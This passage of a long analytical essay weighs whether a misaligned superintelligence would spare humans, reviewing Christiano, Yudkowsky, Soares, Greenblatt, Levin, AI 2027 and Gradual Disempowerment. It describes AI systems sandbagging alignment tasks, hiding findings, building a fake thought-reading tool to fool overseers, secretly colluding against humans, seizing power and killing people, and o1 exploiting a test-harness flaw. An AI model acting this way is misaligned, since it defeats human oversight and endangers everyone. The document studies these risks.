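That is a large loss compared with the Sun's share of everything the AI could eventually reach. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay in leaving for space puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. Those three galaxies are about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, which implies a total of 15 billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, giving humans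 the entire Sun forever would take less than one part in 10²¹ of the stars the AI could reach.

The AI would lose much more from delay. An AI expanding as fast as possible would cover Earth with factories and wreck the climate, so to keep people alive it would have to build more slowly or stop to move them into shelters. At Ord's rate, the losses are as follows.

| Delay | Stars lost | Share of the reachable universe |
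|---|---|---|
| One hour | 34 million | 1 in 44 trillion |
| One day | 820 million | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | 25 billion | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | 300 billion | 1 in 5 billion |

Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would slow the AI down by about a month, and that on MIRI's view, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. A month's delay would lose the AI 25 billion times as much as giving up the Sun, but still only a sixty-billionth of the total. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. A sixty-billionth would be about $1,700 a year from everyone on Earth combined. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

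### Why a low price may not help

Some people who want AI development to go faster say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky compares this to expecting $77 from Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion. That sum is the same share of Arnault's wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, and he still won't send it to a stranger. His fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

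Yudkowsky also calculates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, and the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply that about 200,000 times over. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system, so their survival would depend on what the AI wanted rather than on the size of this one.

Yudkowsky also expects an AI to take all the sunlight rather than stop at a comfortable amount. He argues that companies profit from AIs that persist with hard problems, and that developers would regard an AI that wanted very little as a failure and build another. His example of this persistence is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a hacking test whose target computer had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the surrounding test system, started the target itself and had it print the secret o1 was supposed to steal. He adds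 that an AI may have a hundred different wants, and only one has to be unlimited for the AI always to have a use for more energy.

Arnault is an awkward example because he does give money away. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay put Arnault's donations at about $100 million. Another pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. A third complained, correctly, that the essay never addresses Christiano, though the two arguments are compatible. Christiano thinks a superintelligence would still need a motive to spare humans, but the universe is so large that sparing them would take only a tiny share of its resources. A very weak motive would therefore be enough, and there are a few places one might come from.

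### Trade and promises

Humans might earn a share by trading with the superintelligence. The argument for this relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

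The calculation assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. The principle doesn't rule out that Freedonia could gain even more by seizing Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work didn't always pay for their hay. An AI would likewise keep human workers only if they made better use of their food and sunlight than its own machines would. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

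Deals look more promising before a takeover, while people still have something the AI needs. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the case for bargaining with an AI that is strong enough to try to seize power but not sure of succeeding. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that agents who can't get what they want through cooperation have only uncooperative means left.

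A deal like this might prevent a takeover, but it would do little for people if one happened anyway, because nobody could then punish the AI for breaking its promise. People would therefore need to know in advance, from examining the AI, whether a far more capable version of it would keep the promise. An AI that planned to break its word would try to look just like one that planned to keep it. Anyone able to tell the two apart could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the deal.

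Competition among several AIs would not necessarily help humans either. A commenter on Soares's post noted that the colonial powers constantly fought one another while conquering everyone else, and expected rival AIs to cooperate against humans in the same way.

### Hedging against other powers

An AI that controlled Earth could still be uncertain about what else exists. Aliens might reward it for keeping humans alive, or the world it had conquered might be a test. Matolcsi proposes that if humanity aligns superintelligence, it should create such tests by running many simulations of societies that are about to build AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI inside them. If that AI takes over and commits to leaving the simulated humans alone, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. If it harms the humans, the simulators stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

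An AI that took over a real Earth would then have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to that. If sparing humans means giving up one planet in the real world but gains the AI ten in a simulation, it is worthwhile when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). If the delay from sparing them loses the AI *c* planets, the reward has to exceed *c*(1 − *p*)/*p* planets. Matolcsi thinks humanity could offer a large enough reward. Even if aliens are also racing to claim the universe, he estimates that a year's delay loses the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, and he expects people to be willing to set aside a ten-millionth for such rewards.

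The simulations may not be necessary. In acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other would do the same. Humans in a world where alignment succeeded could then do something for a misaligned superintelligence in a world where it failed, in exchange for the survival of the humans there.

This works only if enough civilisations succeed at alignment and are willing to give up resources in exchange, the AI cares about what they offer, and nobody else can offer it more for something different. Soares doubted most of this in the comments. The most likely rescuers are people in histories that split from ours recently, since they would see the victims as versions of themselves. But if failure was already nearly certain at the time of the split, very few such histories contain survivors. If survival required 75 coin flips to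 all land differently, only about one history in 4 × 10²² would survive, and its people couldn't offer even one star for each lost world if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi and another commenter replied that if chance mattered so little, Soares's own work on AI risk would be pointless too. Soares said he had not meant 75 as an estimate, though his best guess was that saving a doomed Earth would take more flips.

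More distant civilisations would have many more lost worlds to choose from, and other AIs could make competing offers. One commenter pointed out that an AI that had already won could run its own simulations, in which young AIs prosper by ignoring humans. Another doubted that descendants would keep the promise, because they may see no reason to once they are out of danger. Matolcsi shares that worry, which is partly why he wants to commit himself now.

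The proposal shows that an AI with no concern for people might still have a reason to spare them. But the strength of that reason depends on how civilisations nobody has observed would spend their wealth, so it seems hard to be confident either that it is strong or that it is negligible. Those civilisations might also want to buy something other than living people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would scan human brains and sell the scans to aliens, an outcome he still calls death.

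### Concern absorbed in training

Christiano is hopeful mainly because preferences form in messy ways. An AI might care slightly about the civilisation that created it for any number of reasons, and he knows of no intelligent system that reliably wouldn't. He could imagine the chance of slight concern being as low as 50%, but not 10%. Language models somewhat strengthen his case, because the values they learn from human writing include concern for other people.

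Whether an AI's slight concern for humans would be enough to save them depends on how it measures that concern. If it values human survival as much as one extra star, it would let everyone die rather than accept a month's delay, which would lose it 25 billion stars. If it is instead willing to give up a billionth of whatever it turns out to own, it would spare everyone, because that share is 15 galaxies, 60 times what it would lose from the delay.

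In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated how many people a takeover would kill. A commenter objected that an AI that cared slightly about humans could still leave them nothing, comparing it to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that sets aside a share of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks humans show something like it, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. The commenter thought this described humans well but was a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. No experiment has settled the matter,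 because no AI has ever controlled resources on that scale.

The AI's concern must also be for the people who actually exist, and take a form they would accept. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that many details of human kindness could easily have been different, and that a very dissimilar mind's version would differ so much that people might not recognise it as kindness. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* points out that both Buddha and Stalin had at least a sliver of human kindness, so knowing that an AI had inherited a sliver would tell us little about whom it would protect.

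Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He expected it to prefer an edited version of humanity, as the supplement to his later book also argues, and he doesn't count that as survival. The outcome could also be worse than extinction. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected to people who say AI might care enough to keep humans alive but don't mention that it might care in a way that makes their lives terrible.

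### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die on average and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He calls his notes on this low-effort and the subject very speculative. Extinction here means the takeover leads to every human dying within 300 years. He counts it as death if an AI rewires people's minds without their consent, but not if it uploads them to computers and they are happy with that on reflection.

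Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from concern or from trade, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The motive might fail because the AI is impatient, because rival AIs are racing and can't agree to slow down, or because the AI never acts on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he raises to about 75% because the motive might be strong and some AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

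Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people. He adds another 5% for the fight for power, which he expects to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, because an AI that isn't sure of winning may find mass killing useful. A slight concern for humans would do little to prevent those deaths. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and a 75% chance that some people survive, in which case about 35% of humanity still dies. Expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51% of humanity.

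Redwood Research published the notes with a subtitle predicting that large fractions of people will die but literal extinction is unlikely. Greenblatt later became more pessimistic in the comments. He gave perhaps a 35% chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity or does something similarly bad to them, and a 25% chance that it effectively causes extinction.

In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin expects very few outcomes in between. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. The figures are consistent if every takeover falls into the first two groups and takeovers in the second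 group kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89%. On that reading, AI never takes over in the 63% of futures where fewer than 1% of people die, and about a fifth of takeovers kill between 1% and 99% of people.

Levin mainly argues that people would fight back. If the oceans began to boil, humans would resist desperately and either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail all at once, as when an army collapses and massacres follow. Levin compares the range of outcomes to that of plane accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of those on board.

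The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a crash subjects everyone on the plane to the same impact, while humanity is spread across a planet. Resistance also gives an AI a reason to exterminate people only if it threatens the AI. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. A commenter under Soares's post added that an AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person. Levin's argument therefore works best for an AI that is only slightly stronger than its opponents, and Christiano and Greenblatt agree that such an AI is more likely to kill on a large scale. Levin also warns against assuming that a rogue AI would weigh its options rationally, since today's models often misbehave in erratic or openly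 malicious ways. An AI that behaved this way might not be influenced at all by how few resources it would need to spare people.

### Survival without control

If the more optimistic estimates are right, people would usually survive a misaligned takeover but no longer decide anything important. They might live in shelters on a ruined Earth, as uploads, or in a reserve that the AI keeps for its own reasons. They might also live very well. Greenblatt calculates that once the AI has begun to expand, it would lose almost nothing by giving humans a whole star, compared with what it would lose from the initial delay.

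If a misaligned superintelligence left humans a share, that would be a real middle outcome for the people alive at the time, and premise 3 is much too strong in ruling it out. Even Soares didn't claim to be highly confident that humanity wouldn't get a small future somewhere. But the future as a whole might still be close to worthless, and would probably belong in Soares's "Conscious Meh" bin or a lower one.

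Soares told Christiano that he hadn't thought much about who might survive, because it matters so little compared with what happens to the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that it would be deceptive to tell them they will almost certainly die if that isn't true. Soares denied misleading anyone, since he does expect people to die. He also guessed that those who say they care mainly about themselves and their loved ones would find on reflection that they were mistaken.

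## AI 2027: one ending in extinction, one in abundance

The estimates by Greenblatt and Levin cover how a takeover might end but give little detail about the events leading up to it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes those events month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is the former OpenAI researcher who warned about AI that obeys a handful of people. According to the team, the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in an engaging style. The story runs from mid-2025 to a vote in October 2027 and then splits in two. In one ending misaligned AI kills almost everyone, and in the other people solve alignment and become enormously rich.

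### The story up to the vote

The leading AI company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals a copy the next month. Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithms improve only four times as fast as without AI, because programming is not the only thing that limits research.

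Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed and together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is also misaligned. OpenBrain has a document, the Spec, that lists the goals and rules for its models. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and it follows the rest of the Spec only as far as it has to. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

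OpenBrain finds two clues, though no proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. After a public outcry, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

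### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 slightly, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. It designs Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains trust as a very good lobbyist would, by giving excellent advice and trading favours. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans could have kept control.

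In 2028 Agent-5 transforms the economy. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both governments hand over more of their factories and armed forces to the AIs. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty and replace both AIs with a new AI, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but is actually a compromise between the two misaligned AIs.

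Life is wonderful until the robot economy runs out of room. Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas for about three months, then decides that people are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival. The AI also keeps some bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, which sit in offices and approve of everything it does. These creatures closely resemble the edited version of humanity that Soares expects an AI to prefer.

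### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies separately. The copies' contradictory answers show that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it needed to make its successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

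The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. It is still misaligned, but people can read its plans and so can stop it from carrying them out. This requirement cuts the research speedup from 70 times under Agent-4 to 20 times. The researchers train many models, read their reasoning to see where their goals depart from the Spec, and adjust the training until it works. In January 2028 this produces Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 helps to check a more capable model, which helps to design the next. By April Safer-4 is superintelligent, and AIs have written most of the evidence that it is safe.

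The President protects OpenBrain's lead by shutting down the projects of five American rivals and having most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent, afraid of falling further behind, picks a quick alignment method that fails. In July 2028 its misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 agrees to a deal in which it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Both countries then install an AI that will enforce the bargain, which China's leaders believe is an ordinary peace treaty. In 2030 China's own AI systems help protesters overthrow the government without bloodshed, and people begin to settle the solar system.

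| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life in 2029 | Luxurious basic income, cures for most diseases, no poverty | Generous basic income, cures for many diseases, no poverty |
| Who holds power in 2029 | Consensus-1 | The Oversight Committee, through its AI |
| People after mid-2030 | Dead, apart from stored brain scans | Alive and rich |
| Resources in space | All go to misaligned AIs | Most go to Safer-4 and its American partners, the rest to a misaligned AI |

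Someone living in 2029 could hardly tell which of the two endings they were in. Kokotajlo and colleagues use almost the same sentence in both to describe how happily people give up their jobs. People's present comfort is therefore weak evidence of who controls the future.

### What removes the middle

If two members of the committee changed their votes, one ending would become the other. In the scenario, the vote determines both how fast OpenBrain goes and whether its AI is aligned, but these are separate matters. OpenBrain might race and still get an aligned AI, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think is roughly what most people at the leading companies expect. It might also slow down and still fail to align its AI. They also find it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no vote. These branches would mostly lead to the same two endings, so leaving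 them out doesn't explain why AI 2027 has no outcome in between.

Speed explains more of it. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. This is roughly the authors' median guess, but they think the change could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end it would take five years, and Congress, voters and rival companies would face the committee's question many times, with new evidence each time, and could correct a bad answer.

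The misaligned AI also never makes a serious mistake after the vote. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but it waits because humans might still switch it off. As a result, no failed takeover kills thousands of people and frightens the survivors into action. People in the story even take the lack of disasters as a reason to trust AI. A less patient AI would probably give itself away. The model that hacked Hugging Face shows that real systems can cause trouble long before they are ready to take over.

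The extinction in 2030 depends on a further choice. According to a note in the scenario, Agent-5 can be patient because starting to colonise space a few years later would mean giving up only a tiny fraction of what it could reach. By 2030 humans can't resist Consensus-1, so it kills them only because they are in the way. Sparing them would mean giving up just as little, and by Christiano's argument even very slight concern for living people would be enough. Consensus-1 either has no such concern or is satisfied with brain scans. Greenblatt would presumably expect a different outcome in 2030.

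The slowdown ending includes a compromise that should be very unlikely if the two-outcome claim is right. If DeepCent-2 gets a fifth of space and produces nothing of value there, and value is proportional to resources, the future can reach at most 80% of its potential. The compromise happens because two superintelligences are closely enough matched to bargain, so premise 2 fails in the way Narayanan expects, although the humans on one side get only a new government from the deal.

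### Plausibility, criticism and revised dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they say they weren't trying to reach any particular result. They then returned to the vote and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. So only the race ending is their guess about what would happen. They say the slowdown ending requires optimistic technical assumptions, luck, and virtuous people winning power struggles, and they recommend neither path as a plan.

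The level of detail also limits how likely either ending can be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, while accepting that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of happening as told. Two such stories leave most of the probability to other possibilities, so they can't rule out outcomes between extinction and abundance. That would take explicit probabilities for all outcomes, such as those Alexander gave in 2026, which a later section compares with other people's.

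MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario, especially its emphasis on AI that improves itself, but calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The review also acknowledges that the slowdown ending isn't meant to be realistic. The scenario's authors would agree that this ending is optimistic, though they call it their best guess about how people could muddle through. This dispute matters less to the two-outcome claim than it seems to, because someone who thinks the good ending needs a miracle can still believe that nothing lies between the two.

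Critics have also questioned the dates. The authors' forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Several newspapers presented this as a retreat from a confident prediction about 2027. In response, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, pointed out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the authors had never been confident of any particular year, and that the newspapers had compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with medians in the new one.

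The dates have since moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They also acknowledged that, contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects and the leading companies' security was weaker than OpenBrain's. They said their largest error was expecting the public to become much more concerned about AI.

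None of these changes adds another ending, because premise 1 is about how fast AI improves after it matches people, and that improvement can still be fast if it starts later. A technical revision in the August update matters more. The earlier model ignored the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. Including that time makes very fast improvement less likely, which gives people somewhat more time to notice mistakes.

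### A committee in charge of the aligned AI

Premise 4 is that AI with the right aims delivers nearly everything people want. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 obeys the Spec, which only the Oversight Committee can change. The committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Its joint orders outrank those of any one member, and all members can read the records of how the others use the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions a group of experts and gives no details.

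The abundant ending has several worrying features. The public version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to make people feel more positive about AI. It answers personal questions as honestly as it can, except on certain topics. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly targets real crime, but nothing outside the committee seems able to prevent broader use.

In an appendix on who rules the future, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the arrangement can't last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand it back. The committee would then have to surrender its power or use the AIs to end democracy, and the authors find both plausible. If members disagreed, one might alert Congress. A divided committee couldn't turn every AI against Congress, so control might pass to Congress and later to the public. A larger group is also more likely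 to include people who care about outsiders.

But some committee members might want to rule, and others might fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. Safer-4 could offer them a nonviolent plan that was almost certain to work, perhaps one that kept elections going while shaping what voters wanted. They could probably then hold power indefinitely. AI 2027 expects the members to have foreseen all this and fought over it among themselves in 2028, before the public knew about the issue. A note borrows C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners", for people who decide what all later generations will be like, and applies it to the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterparts in one ending and to the committee in the other.

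If the committee gives up its power, premise 4 may hold, although a later section discusses how even a free and rich society might fall far short of the best possible future. If the committee keeps its power, most people could still live very well, but under rulers they can never remove. That would be a middle outcome for the people alive at the time, and it doesn't require anyone to lose control of an AI. How much of the long-run future would be lost depends on what the rulers wanted to do with the rest of the universe.

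A defender of premise 4 could answer that Safer-4 was never fully aligned, because its aims match the committee's wishes and not what people in general would want on reflection. This is a fair reading of the premise, but it leaves a gap in the argument for only two outcomes. That argument covers AI with the right aims and AI that pursues wrong aims of its own, but not AI that reliably obeys a few people. OpenBrain builds this third kind, which was also missing from Soares's table.

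Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest ways to prevent a power grab, which have to be in place while somebody can still insist on them. Developers could train military AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and train research AIs to refuse to secretly change their successors' goals. Companies could also give many people access to the most powerful advice, so that no faction has much better advice than the others.

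### Which problems can wait for aligned AI

*AI 2027* refers readers to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published three weeks earlier, for a longer list of problems that alignment would leave open. To show why speed makes these problems harder, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb is dropped three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought a decision made within a day would have been much riskier than the actual one. The faster pace matters because people can't think ten times faster to keep up, and most parliaments and courts can't work ten times faster either.

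There is a strong argument for the all-or-nothing view they oppose. If AI will be better than people at solving problems other than alignment, people should work on alignment and leave the rest until later. An aligned superintelligence could forecast the effects of laws, check politicians' arguments and enforce treaties between sides that don't trust each other. It could even use secrets in a negotiation and then forget them. The slowdown ending reflects this optimism, with Safer-4 managing job losses smoothly and helping avert a war.

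MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the view for some problems. People have little reason to search for new drugs themselves if AI will soon do it far faster. They would also mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and on methods for reshaping people's preferences, since both will probably arrive late. Some other problems can be deliberately delayed. For example, countries could agree to send no probes beyond the solar system for a while, and use the time to ask a superintelligence how best to divide up the stars.

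Other problems arrive before a superintelligence that could help solve them. New bioweapons and drones may need only moderately advanced AI, and one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. A human power grab may also come early, because an AI helping a president or chief executive starts with an army, a budget or a data center, and so can succeed with less ability than an AI acting alone. An aligned superintelligence that arrived later couldn't restore the balance of power, because it would belong to the people who had seized control.

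Some other problems can be settled only while power is still spread out. Suppose America has an 80% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and China has a 20% chance, and that each values resources in proportion to the square root of the amount it gets. Before the race is over, both gain by agreeing that America will get 80% of all resources and China 20%, whoever wins.

| | Value of gambling on the race | Value of the agreed share |
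|---|---|---|
| America | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| China | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Once America has won, it has no selfish reason to share, because having everything is worth 1 to it and keeping its promise is worth 0.89. The deal therefore has to be made early and has to bind the winner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard. The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone would now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but the likely winners will stop agreeing once they know who they are. Delay closes other opportunities too, since treaties and changes of leadership take years. Rules set early can also last, as the Outer Space Treaty has, almost unchanged, for nearly sixty years.

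Even when good advice is available, leaders may ignore it. Safer-3 offers the President a choice between doing nothing, racing to crush China, and making a deal that gives both sides most of what they want. The President chooses to race. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that leaders already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and could likewise choose an AI that flatters them.

The dangerous stage before superintelligence still matters in *AI 2027*, even though events there move faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. This weakens the opposing view, which is strongest if AI improves so quickly that the stage hardly exists. Months before Safer-4 exists, OpenBrain has absorbed its rivals' computing power and the committee has written itself into the chain of command. Whom an aligned superintelligence will obey is therefore decided before there is one to consult.

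Kokotajlo and several of his co-authors now want AI development to be slower and power to be less concentrated. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls the least bad plan it knows of. Under the plan, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), America and China would agree to a verified slowdown. Several companies in several countries would then develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

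## Gradual disempowerment: a slow route to losing control

Spreading the development of superintelligence over a decade, as *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes, would give people more time to catch an AI that schemes against them, but it would do less to prevent a loss of control that involves no scheming. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loss, in which no AI seizes power. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand over work and decisions to AIs because AIs handle them better, until humans can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

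### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though often badly. This is partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so neglecting people too much would harm them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They argue that if AI ended it, votes and purchases would lose much of their influence too.

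The economist Tyler Cowen objected that humans were never in control of history. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that the argument doesn't depend on anyone having been in charge. When things got bad enough, people could strike, rebel or stop producing to force those in power to respond, and AI threatens that leverage.

In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. When earlier machines took over some tasks, people could move to others, but AI that is better at every task leaves no others to move to. A company that keeps its human staff has higher costs than its rivals, so even reluctant managers come under pressure to replace their workers. As wages shrink, people spend less, and companies have less reason to make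 food and houses rather than more data centers.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what citizens think, and one with automated police doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse an order. AI would also give governments new ways to influence what citizens believe.

The argument about culture is the most original. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop working, or to die, used to lose to movements whose members stayed alive and productive. Once AIs can write books, make arguments and provide companionship, a culture can flourish while harming the people in it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response, agrees that this makes cultural change more dangerous.

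If people lost influence in only one of these systems, they could use the others to win it back. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, or customers could boycott them. But companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, and the new laws would let them grow faster still.

Later papers disagree about where this spiral starts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts in culture, because people's values guide how they run the state and the economy. Distorted values lead to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation, and weak regulation to more AI, which distorts values further. The paper treats social media's effects as proof that this has begun, but the work it cites for them dates from 2014, so the claim is better read as a hypothesis. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*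 (2026) instead emphasises where governments direct their attention. They rush to rescue an industry that visibly collapses but ignore the slow decline of people's role in the economy. In the paper's scenario, elections continue, but the representatives merely approve what AI systems recommend.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that gradual disempowerment could begin before any AI works alone. People will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. If these teams are more efficient, they will win even when the assistants have led the humans on them to produce work that fits human values less well.

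### Kings, oil states and colonies

Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with several historical comparisons. One is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends little on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government, so the two countries are a better example of comfort without power than of ruin. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives.

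David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, also draws a comparison with the English aristocracy, in a passage quoted in Robert Wiblin's introduction to their interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to others. Kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. Owning nearly everything before a transformation evidently doesn't guarantee owning much after it. But dukes and kings usually stayed rich, and they lost their power to other humans.

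Indigenous peoples fared much worse when colonial economies and governments grew up around them. Many lost their land and languages, and many died. One difference is that the colonists wanted the land these peoples lived on, whereas factory owners could get rich without taking aristocrats' land. AI companies will want land and energy, which people also need.

### Ten times the output for the same wages

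Suppose AI multiplies a country's output by ten while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, and the number of workers and the price level stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| All other income | 40 | 940 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 6% |

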